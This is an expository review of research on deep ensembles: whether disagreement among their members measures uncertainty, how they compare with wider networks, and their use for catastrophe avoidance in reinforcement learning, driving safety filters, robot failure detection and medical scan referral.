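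|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 | 94.26% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.26% |
| Ensemble of VGG-11 | 93.44% | CINIC-10 | 67.88% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet | 93.68% | CINIC-10 | 69.10% |
| One WideResNet-18-2 | 93.93% | CINIC-10 | 68.59% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32% | CINIC-10 | 68.84% |

Models with equal average scores could still do well on different images, so the researchers also looked at individual images. For each one, they calculated how much the ensemble and the WideResNet each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18 score, so both models have more room to improve on images where that network happened to do badly.

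To control for this, Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a second single network of similar accuracy, and separately replaced the large network, a WideResNet, with a second ensemble. The ensemble and the large network were about as similar to each other as two ensembles or two large networks are, with no statistically significant difference between the original pairing and the other two. They conclude that an ensemble's disagreement on an input estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

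A single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, but the two need different amounts of memory and computation. Four copies of a network have four times as many weights as one, whereas making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights by about 16, because each unit in one layer connects to each unit in the next. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the budget.

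### Shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

Ensembles might handle shifted data better than a single larger network even if they are no better at detecting the shift. Accuracy on shifted data usually rises with accuracy on ordinary data, and when the first is plotted against the second for many networks, the points lie close to a line. Researchers call a model effectively robust if it lies above this line, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

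The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. A straight line relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2 accounted for 99.4% of the variation among single networks and 99.5% among ensembles, with nearly the same slope. The pattern also held for log loss and the Brier score, for ensembles of different architectures, and for single networks that imitate an ensemble, such as those with Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles therefore do about as well on shifted images as any single network that performs equally well on unshifted ones.

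The evidence on calibration is less clear. Across single networks, the standard calibration error on ordinary data had no consistent relationship to the error on shifted data, so there was no trend against which to compare ensembles. With CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted set, ensembles had some advantage by this measure. Abe and colleagues relied on a related score that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, single networks' scores followed a line, and ensembles lay on the same line. On ImageNet, the networks fell into two groups by architecture, and one line explained only about 11% of the variation.

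An older result also seems to conflict with that of Abe and colleagues. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but it did not match an ensemble of ten on moderately or heavily distorted photographs. The two findings are compatible if doubling was not enough. Abe and colleagues selected single networks that were already as accurate as the ensemble, which Ovadia and colleagues did not do.

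Later researchers have remained cautious about ensembles but still use them. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once each member is properly calibrated. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a way to build an ensemble with little computation, by rounding the weights of a single trained language model. It also repeats the warning that one larger network may provide the same benefits. Abe and colleagues themselves recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network's performance, but they consider it dangerous to assume that an ensemble solves the problems that single networks have with shifted data.

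### Unseen classes

None of these experiments included images from outside the known classes. Such images have no correct label, so accuracy on them cannot be plotted and there is no line for the ensemble to follow. Controlling for the members' average uncertainty would still work on these images, but Abe and colleagues did not try it.

The result might not carry over to objects from new classes. Blurring a photograph of a cat can make every member less confident in the same way, because the features they all learned to detect are fainter. An object from a new class may have clear features that different members associate with different known classes. The members would then be confident but contradict one another, so V would be high while their average uncertainty stayed low. This happened with the handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class, when the networks were given a digit left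 out of training.

Whether disagreement between ensemble members adds information beyond their individual confidence probably depends on the new class. Members trained on digits agree on a digit when shown letters such as I. In the *probly* benchmark, ensembles gave hardly any gain on unfamiliar ImageNet images that resembled the training classes.

An ensemble is not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper about networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. It detects that an input is unfamiliar only if its members happen to give different outputs for it, and users have to check on real examples whether they do.

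### What disagreement measures in very large networks

The experiments suggest a link between disagreement and the benefit of a larger network. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a version of this link for a simplified kind of network in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 experiments, so the proof is not an independent confirmation.

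The simplified network, called a random-feature model, has D units whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the last layer:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x).

Here ωᵢ are the random weights of unit i, φ gives the unit's output, and θᵢ is the number learned in training. Dern and colleagues consider overparameterised models, in which D is larger than the number of training examples N. Infinitely many choices of θ then fit every training example exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. The seed affects the result only through the random weights ωᵢ.

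Under mild conditions on these weights, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model at every input. If training also includes a small penalty on large weights, the difference between the two predictions grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

The comparison is similar for ensembles and networks of finite size. Averaging ten independent models divides the variance across seeds by 10, and making one model ten times wider reduces it by nearly the same factor. In a special case with Gaussian features, the variance is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of units and N is the number of training examples. With 12 training examples, increasing the width from 200 to 2,000 units therefore divides the variance by 1,987/187, or 10.6. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary small networks on Californian house prices,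 and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had nearly the same error. The 2022 comparison matched ensembles and single networks by accuracy instead of size.

The theorem also gives the variance a meaning. Since the average over seeds is the prediction of the infinitely wide model, the variance across seeds is

E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²],

where h∞ is the infinitely wide model. It is the expected squared change in the prediction if one replaced the network with an infinitely wide one. That is a fact about the size of the network, and it need not track how far the input is from the training data.

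With Gaussian features, the variance across seeds is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process, so it grows with distance from the data, as it should. Earlier theoretical work often assumed such features, but Dern and colleagues show that this proportionality depends on the assumption and fails for more realistic features. With ReLU units, six training points and a width of 200, the variance across seeds and the Gaussian process variance had clearly different shapes across the range of inputs.

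It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks, because their earlier layers learn too. Dern and colleagues say that random-feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. The results also don't apply to models with fewer units than training examples, where averaging makes the prediction smoother and the ensemble can differ considerably from one large model.

The size of the disagreement can be misleading. Suppose that predictions for some input vary across seeds with a variance of 0.04. One team trains ten networks and measures this variance. A second team uses the same data to train ten groups of ten networks, averages the predictions within each group and measures the variance among the ten averages. Because the seeds are independent, this second variance is 0.04/10 = 0.004. The second team knows nothing more about the input than the first, but if both teams refer cases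 with a variance above 0.01, only the first team refers this one.

The second team's number correctly measures stability, since retraining would change its averages less. But suppose the average over all possible seeds is wrong by 0.3. The expected squared error is then 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 for one network and 0.09 + 0.004 = 0.094 for an average of ten. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that can be detected from disagreement, so that part falls from 31% of the total to 4%.

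### Shrinking disagreement

The second team has built an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied what happens to uncertainty estimates in such a system. The disagreement among all the networks splits exactly into disagreement between the groups and disagreement within them:

I(all networks) = I(between groups) + I(within groups),

where I is the mutual information from the entropy split. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same prediction and the first term on the right goes to zero. The second term does not, so the information is still available to anyone who looks inside the groups.

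Kirsch first showed this on a toy problem, training networks to learn a sine curve from four points. The disagreement between ten groups of networks fell steadily as each group grew to 64 networks, even far from the four points.

Kirsch then divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on images of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for telling these images from CIFAR-10 images fell slightly. Kirsch notes that this drop is about as large as the gap between the best detection methods and plain confidence. Part of the drop may come from having fewer groups as their size increased. Two groups give a much cruder estimate than 24, and their mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

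Single networks show a similar pattern as they get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing, repeating experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath. The table compares the narrowest networks with networks 128 times as wide.

| | Narrowest | 128 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 97.97% | 98.50% |
| Mean mutual information on digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
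| Mean mutual information on clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC for detecting clothing | 0.824 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half in the wider networks, but detection improved slightly because disagreement on familiar digits fell by three quarters. The ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits rose from about 6 to 11. However, a threshold chosen for the narrow networks would refer far fewer pictures of clothing if it were used with the wide ones. Wider networks also don't always improve detection. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found much worse detection in wider networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10.

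Kirsch proposes that a wide network is a kind of ensemble. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, which might average over many different internal predictors as an explicit ensemble averages over networks. If so, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members should disagree less than narrower networks would. This has some theoretical support, since infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their seed, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the size of the training steps.

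To look for the hidden predictors, Kirsch took a single wide network and learned ten masks, each keeping only some of its weights. He chose the masks to classify digits well and to differ as much as possible. The ten masked networks had an average mutual information of 0.086 on clothing, not far below the 0.114 of ten separately trained wide networks. Kirsch says this does not prove the hypothesis. The procedure rewards the masks for differing, so it may have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it. The masked networks were no better than the original network alone at distinguishing clothing from digits by entropy, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.843.

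Similar experiments on large pretrained image classifiers had mixed results. Kirsch split each classifier into predictions for different parts of the image. For one group of architectures, this helped decide which predictions to accept, but calibration got worse, and the benefit shrank when he rescaled the confidences beforehand. The same loss of disagreement occurs in ensembles of random forests, so the effect of explicit averaging is not specific to neural networks.

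### A frequentist justification

Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion about what deep ensembles measure. They found that the seed causes more variation than the choice of training examples. Their argument is frequentist, based on how much predictions would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with new data rather than on a prior over the weights.

Their starting point is still Bayesian. They take the mutual information between the label and the weights as the correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, and work out how it behaves when there are many training examples. With two classes it is approximately

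v / [2p(1 − p)],

where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the predicted probability over different training sets. Since v falls in proportion to the number of examples, so does the epistemic uncertainty. The denominator makes the same spread count for more when the outcome is nearly certain. If v is 0.0004, a standard deviation of two percentage points, the formula gives 0.0008 for p = 0.5 and 0.0042 for p = 0.95, with natural logarithms. Predictions that vary around 50% may reflect a real coin toss, whereas variation around 95% means that the model has yet to learn how predictable the case is.

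Jain and Bates prove that retraining on randomly reweighted data estimates this quantity correctly as the data grow. On the four tasks, the disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed component of that estimate, and the two ranked the test inputs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the largest part of a valid estimate. They cite a 2025 paper by Jiménez and colleagues with a similar finding for regression.

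Their own illustration includes a case where this would fail. They fit a logistic regression, a classifier with only two adjustable numbers, and show that reweighting the data reproduces the Bayesian uncertainty very closely. Training this model leads to the same single best solution from any starting point, so ensemble members that differed only in their seeds would all agree. The uncertainty is still real, and all of it comes from the data. Infinitely wide networks that converge to the same function would have the same problem.

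The practical advice from Jain and Bates also shows how close the accounts are. They suggest that training a larger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data, because variation from seeds is the larger component. But additional seeds contain no new information about the world, so they cannot reduce a lack of knowledge. They only average out the variation from seeds, as the second team's averaging did when it reduced the variance from 0.04 to 0.004. The variation from the data remains, which is roughly 17% to 35% of the total by the ratios that Jain and Bates report.

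The theorems concern different situations, so they do not contradict each other. Jain and Bates assume that the network can represent the true relationship and that enough data would determine its weights. Dern and colleagues assume more units than training examples, so that many settings of the last layer fit the data equally well. Jain and Bates admit that their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Deep ensembles are not guaranteed to converge to the exact Bayesian answer, but *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* adds that methods with this guarantee have not beaten them in practice.

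The real disagreement is over how to interpret variation between seeds. Jain and Bates treat it as most of the epistemic uncertainty, while Dern and colleagues argue that it generally can't be interpreted that way. The experiments so far do not settle the question. Jain and Bates compared two estimates of uncertainty with each other but did not compare either with actual errors. They also used fairly small networks: ResNet-18 models, a small classifier on top of a pretrained network, and a language model with 14.5 million parameters. If Kirsch's pattern holds more generally, the seed component would shrink in wider networks and could stop being the larger one. Repeating Jain and Bates's measurements at several widths would test this directly.

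## Avoiding lava in gridworld and CoinRun

The experiments so far scored each prediction separately. An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it encounters next, and a single bad one can be irreversible. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether ensembles prevent such mistakes. They trained agents in two simple games that contain lava, then counted how often the agents ended up in it on new maps. The agents had encountered lava in training, so only its position was new. At test time they had one attempt per map and could not learn from it.

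In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to collect as much reward as possible. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. A value function estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from a given state, or after taking a given action in that state.

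### Lava on small maps

The first game uses gridworld maps of 5 by 5 cells, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, entering the lava gives −1, and either ends the attempt. After 50 steps the attempt ends with a reward of 0. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. In one version of the game the agent saw the whole map. In a harder version it had a view of only 3 by 3 cells and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved.

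Each agent used a Q-network, which takes the state s as its input and gives an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a. After a step that earns the reward r and leads to the state s′, training reduces the squared error

[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²,

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The estimate for an action therefore moves towards the reward it earned plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Future rewards count in full, so the ideal value is −1 for stepping into the lava and 1 for any action that leaves the goal within reach. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

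Kenton and colleagues trained nine Q-networks independently, each from different starting weights. One ensemble averaged the nine estimates for each action and took the action with the highest average. Another took a majority vote on the best action.

They also trained a separate network, called a blocker, to recognise dangerous actions. During the agent's training they stored every state and action, with a label for whether a catastrophe occurred, and the blocker learned to predict this label. At test time it checks the agent's preferred action. If the predicted probability of a catastrophe exceeds a threshold, the agent tries its next-best action, and if the blocker rejects every action, the attempt ends.

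Good performance on the training maps did not make an agent safe on new ones. After training on 1,000 maps, single Q-networks entered the lava on some new maps. When they failed to reach the goal, they often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time. Ensembles and blockers reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training maps. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal more often but barely changed the catastrophe rate.

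The blocker improved safety, but agents trained on more than 100 maps solved fewer new maps with it than without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was too cautious and ended attempts that would have succeeded. They add that in a real application, avoiding catastrophes would matter much more than solving most maps.

In one test state, going left would take the agent into the lava. One of the nine networks gave this action the highest value, so an agent using that network alone would have entered the lava. A different action had the highest average value across the nine networks. The blocker, with a threshold of 0.5, also blocked going left.

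Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mistaken network estimates 0.6 for going left and 0.5 for going up, while the other eight each estimate −0.8 for left and 0.7 for up. The averages are −0.64 for left and 0.68 for up, so the ensemble goes up. Averaging can also overrule a mistaken majority if the other members' estimates are extreme enough, as in the earlier example with danger probabilities.

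### Voting in CoinRun

The second game was CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and limited the agent to six actions, such as jumping to the right or standing still. These changes cut training from 256 million steps to 10 million.

They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The network also learns a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state.

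Kenton and colleagues trained five agents with different starting weights on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. The voting ensemble drew one action from each agent and took the most common one. The averaging ensemble averaged the agents' scores before the softmax and drew a single action from the result.

Neither ensemble had significantly fewer catastrophes or solved significantly more levels than the average single agent. There was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

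Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains why the CoinRun results differ from the gridworld results. In the gridworld, the catastrophe comes exactly one step after the dangerous action. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps at the wrong moment lands in the lava a few steps later and cannot avoid the lava once it has jumped. Training has to connect the jump with its delayed result, and even a perfect ensemble vote cannot save the agent when the lava is one step away. A blocker has the same limitation, because it learns to stop the last action before a catastrophe, not an earlier one that makes the catastrophe inevitable.

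The rewards may also have contributed. In the gridworld, the agent lost no points for running out of time and 1 point for touching lava. In CoinRun, it received −5 for either, so it had less reason to prefer a harmless failure to a fatal one.

The CoinRun vote also had an advantage that does not depend on differences between the networks. Suppose five identical agents each choose a fatal jump 10% of the time and the same safe action otherwise. If their random draws are independent, a majority chooses the jump only 0.86% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Voting therefore suppresses rare actions, much as always taking the most probable action would. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tested the effect of always taking the most probable action on ProcGen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun. With the same trained agents and the same unseen levels, switching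 to this rule from randomly drawn actions raised some scores and lowered others.

Comparing a single agent with a vote therefore mixes the effect of having several networks with the effect of less random behaviour. The vote brought no clear improvement even with both effects combined, so random draws were probably not the main cause of the catastrophes.

Another weakness of the CoinRun result is that each training set had only one ensemble, made up of all five agents trained on it. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much the result would have changed with a different five agents, and it could have missed a modest benefit.

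### Calling for help

An ensemble that does not choose better actions might still give a useful warning. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a score that combines the five agents' estimates of the current state's value,

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are constants. The agent calls for help when U exceeds a threshold. A low mean and a high standard deviation are both plausible signs of danger, so a natural choice is a negative α and a positive β.

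For example, take α = −1, β = 1 and a threshold of 0. If all five agents estimate a value of 2, U is −2 and the agent carries on. If they estimate 5, 4, 3, 1 and −3, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 2.8, so U is 0.8 and the agent calls for help. A rule that used only the mean would treat the two states alike.

Kenton and colleagues ran the averaging ensemble once on each of 1,000 new levels and measured how well U predicted a catastrophe within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For agents trained on 10 levels, adding the standard deviation clearly improved one-step predictions over using the mean alone. The benefit shrank with longer predictions or more training levels. Predicting a catastrophe ten steps ahead was much harder than predicting one in the next step, whichever score they used. They reported these results as curves, without exact figures.

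The ensemble's disagreement was therefore most useful when it was too late to avoid the lava. One step before the lava, a CoinRun agent is usually already in the air, and a human who took over could not save it. The warning could be more useful in a system with an emergency stop that works at the last moment. Kenton and colleagues tested only the prediction, and nobody acted on the calls for intervention.

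False alarms also add up over a long series of decisions. If a level takes 200 steps and the rule gives a false alarm on 5% of them, the human receives ten needless calls per level.

All the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the results concern gaps in the training data rather than new kinds of danger. This may explain why disagreement helped most when there were only 10 training levels.

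*Leave no Trace* (2017) had already used several value functions to decide when to stop. Its agent learns one policy for its task and another for returning to its starting point. An ensemble estimates the value of returning, and the agent aborts the task when the highest, average or lowest estimate, depending on the rule chosen, falls below a threshold. On a gridworld, the agent explored efficiently only with the rule that used the highest estimate, and with the more cautious rules it failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. In simulated tasks with continuous movements, the choice of rule made little difference. *Leave no Trace* suggests that an ensemble helps mainly by making predictions in new states less biased, and that the exact rule matters less.

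### Split votes near an unknown obstacle

Sometimes a monitor has access only to the action each member chooses, not to the underlying values. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) developed an alarm for this case in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. It counts how many members choose each action and calculates the variance of the counts. A low variance means that the members disagree. If all eight members choose up, the counts for the four directions are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 12. If they split evenly between up and right, the variance is 4.

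However, members can disagree when there is no danger. If the goal is up and to the right, going up is as good as going right, and well-trained agents may split evenly between the two. Image classification rarely has this problem, because an image usually has one correct label.

To remove such harmless splits, Eilers and colleagues replace the unknown obstacle with one from training and count the choices again. They then subtract the variance for the original scene from the variance for the altered one. If the members split 4 to 4 in both scenes, the difference is zero. If they agree near the known obstacle and split near the unknown one, the difference is 8, which suggests that the unknown obstacle caused the disagreement.

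They trained the agents on 10 by 10 grids with ten obstacles, then added one obstacle of a new kind. They considered every combination of positions for the agent and the new obstacle, and assumed that the agent would avoid the obstacle whenever the alarm sounded.

| Method | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4.16% | none |
| Variance of the counts | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Difference from the familiar scene | 0.25% | 11.2% |

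The plain count removed about 90% of the hazards. Comparing it with a familiar scene removed more than a third of the rest, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. But this comparison requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and what could suitably replace it, and a system with that information would hardly need an ensemble to detect the object. Eilers and colleagues leave the choice of a familiar scene to future work.

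### Votes among driving filters

A safety filter checks the action that another controller proposes and replaces it if it is dangerous. The gridworld blocker is a simple example. Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, tested ensembles of such filters on DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated car journeys based on real accident reports, with 57,000 frames from six cameras on the car. They counted the actions in the five frames before a collision as unsafe, so a filter that recognises these actions can intervene before the impact. This addresses part of the timing problem in CoinRun.

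Many of their filters learn a control barrier function B, a score that should be zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the filter allows an action if

rate of change of B ≥ −γB,

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5, the score may fall by at most 1 per second when B is 2, but by only 0.1 per second when B is 0.2. The car therefore has to become more careful as it approaches the boundary. With an exact function and known physics, this condition guarantees safety. A neural network only approximates the function, so the guarantee is lost, and Tabbara and Sibai hoped that an ensemble would make the filter more reliable.

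They trained 30 filters, five for each combination of three training methods and two pretrained image networks. The five filters in each group differed in their starting weights and training settings. In a vote, an action counted as safe only if more than half of the filters classified it that way. The table gives results for two of the training methods: iDBF, which learns a barrier function, and DH, which directly learns a boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The rows for single networks are averages over several training runs.

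| Filter | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One iDBF network | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| Vote of five iDBF networks | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| One deeper iDBF network | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| One DH network | 28.2% | 89.5% |
| Vote of five DH networks | 23.9% | 98.4% |
| Vote of all 30 networks | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Average of the same 30 | 90.5% | 53.5% |

A vote among five similar iDBF networks added only one or two percentage points. A vote among all 30 networks blocked considerably more unsafe actions while allowing about as many safe ones. This supports the view that different training methods and pretrained networks provide more useful variety than new starting weights.

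Voting can strengthen a bias that the networks share, as it does with the DH networks. A single DH network wrongly rejects most safe actions, and the vote rejects even more. The vote also catches nearly all unsafe actions, but it rejects three quarters of the safe ones, which would leave a car hardly able to drive.

The best vote still let through 19% of unsafe actions and blocked 23% of safe ones. Averaging the same 30 networks gave a much more permissive filter. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, since a stricter one would have made the average block more actions, both safe and unsafe. The threshold may also partly explain the result of the deeper network, which had about eight times as many parameters as an ordinary member. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that this network overfitted the small dataset. Its poor result doesn't refute the earlier finding that larger image classifiers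 can match ensembles, because those classifiers had much more data relative to the difficulty of their task.

Running two networks first and taking the vote of 30 only when they disagree saves most of the computation. When each of the two networks was about equally accurate on safe and unsafe actions, they disagreed in 21.7% of cases. This method allowed 77.6% of safe actions and blocked 75.8% of unsafe ones. It misses more dangers than the full vote because the full vote isn't used when both networks give the same wrong answer.

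Tabbara and Sibai also trained filters on four simulated towns and tested them on three others. A vote among iDBF networks made 2.4% fewer errors than the average member network on actions in the familiar towns and 0.9% fewer in the new ones. With the third training method, SABLAS, the reductions were 10.7% and 9.4%. The new towns looked different but had similar accidents, so this was a mild test. The filters classified recorded actions rather than controlling a car, so the results don't show how many collisions they would have prevented.

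### Asking for help in unfamiliar levels

A harder test changes the levels so that the agent's learned behaviour is wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random positions. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

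The agent could ask an expert, a second agent trained on the changed levels, to choose its next action. It asked when its own action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for instance when even the most probable action had a low probability. On 1,000 levels, this raised the success rate even when the agent asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because help then came earlier in the level.

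Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how far an input is from the training inputs. It did about as well as asking for help at random when applied to the agent's internal features.

To find out what was missing, they trained two more systems on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. The one given the game's images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The features apparently contained no information about the coin, since the agent had never needed that information to earn a reward.

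This experiment used a single agent. Five agents trained on the same levels could all learn to ignore the coin, and their disagreement would then not reveal the problem until they reached the wall.

The difficulty also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Each method had to balance the reward against a penalty for asking for help. None was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. The practical methods used a single agent's outputs or measured how unfamiliar its input was, so the comparison does not show whether an ensemble would do better.

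Danesh and colleagues also had to choose the thresholds without access to the test levels or the expert. They trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few levels and let it ask the fully trained agent for help on the full training set. They then used the threshold that worked best there on the test levels. In most environments it did nearly as well as a threshold chosen on the test levels, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions. The same procedure could set α, β and the threshold in the rule from Kenton and colleagues.

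An agent can also decide when to ask for help based on similarity instead of disagreement. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) theoretically analyzes an agent that can ask a mentor. It assumes that an action the mentor has approved for a similar input is probably safe for the current one too. The agent can then ask when it has seen nothing similar before, even if every member of an ensemble would confidently agree. This requires a similarity measure that reflects danger. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, so a measure that compares pixels could miss the change.

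Recent work on robots measures disagreement among large models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as taking the average distance between the movements that different ensemble members generate. To avoid training several such models, Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made four copies of one trained model and added small random changes to their weights. The robot follows the original model, and an alarm sounds when the movements predicted by the five versions differ too much.

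Lee and Har tested this in 6,000 simulated attempts with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. With five versions of the model, the AUROC for separating failed from successful attempts averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 when they kept the weights fixed and varied only the random noise from which the model generates its movements. With two versions, the average was only slightly lower, at 0.852. The AUROC depended much more on the task, ranging from 0.640 to 0.961 across twelve groups of tests.

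They set the alarm threshold from successful attempts at familiar tasks, to keep false alarms on those tasks rare. When the alarm caught a failed attempt, it sounded on average a little over halfway through. That leaves more time to intervene than a warning one step before the lava, although some failures begin before the alarm sounds. In 50 attempts by a real robot arm with a cup of an unfamiliar colour, the AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector that measured how unfamiliar the model's internal features were.

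## Medical image segmentation and referral to a human

In CoinRun, the ensemble's warning usually came too late to act on. With medical images there is more time, because a clinician can check a doubtful result before anyone uses it. A network might outline a tumour so that doctors can measure its growth or plan radiotherapy. Checking every outline by hand is slow, since one scan can have more than a hundred slices and show dozens of organs. An ensemble would save work if disagreement among its networks indicated which scans need checking.

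Segmentation means giving every point of an image a label, such as "tumour" or "background". In a three-dimensional scan, these points are voxels. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, which compares the region A that the network outlined with a reference region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of voxels in A. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If both contain 100 voxels and share 80, the Dice score is 0.8. The same 20 misplaced voxels in a region of 1,000 would give 0.98, so small structures get low scores more easily.

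The reference segmentation is usually a human outline, and human outlines also differ from one another. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) compared two experts' outlines of the stomach and bowel on ten radiotherapy scans and found a Dice score of only 0.847.

### Ranking scans by disagreement

An ensemble gives an uncertainty value for every voxel, but a clinic deciding which scans to check needs one number per scan. Averaging over the voxels works poorly because uncertainty is high along the edge of a structure even when the outline is good. Scans with large structures therefore look uncertain merely because they contain more edge.

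A better option is to compare the members' finished outlines. Five members form ten pairs, and each pair has a Dice score. One minus the average of these ten scores measures the members' disagreement without requiring a reference outline.

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) tested this score on six datasets, five of which included altered or unfamiliar test images, such as scans from other hospitals or scanner manufacturers. Pairwise Dice between five networks trained with different seeds was the best method overall, and the same score with Monte Carlo dropout was a close second.

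A detector that measures how far a scan is from the training data was the best at recognising unfamiliar scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding bad segmentations. The network may segment most scans from a new hospital well, even though all of them are unfamiliar.

The following invented example of referral lists ten scans in order of disagreement. Error is one minus the Dice score against the reference.

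| Scan | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| G | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| H | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| J | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The average error across the ten scans is 0.20. If the clinic has time to check two scans, it refers A and B, and the average error of the other eight is 0.15. If it referred two scans at random, the expected average would stay at 0.20. With a perfect ranking, it would refer J and A, and the average would fall to 0.11.

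Scan J has the worst outline and the lowest disagreement between networks. Suppose its tumour covers 400 voxels, and all five networks mark the whole tumour plus the same 1,200 voxels of healthy tissue. The Dice score is then 2 × 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.40. Because the five outlines are nearly identical, a clinic that checked the scans with the most disagreement first would reach J last.

Zenk and colleagues found kidney scans on which the networks agreed on the wrong region, outlining masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney. Failures were easier to detect on prostate scans. Some patients had a coil in the rectum during the scan, which never occurred in the training data, and the networks made severe errors on these scans, but their outlines often differed enough to reveal the failure.

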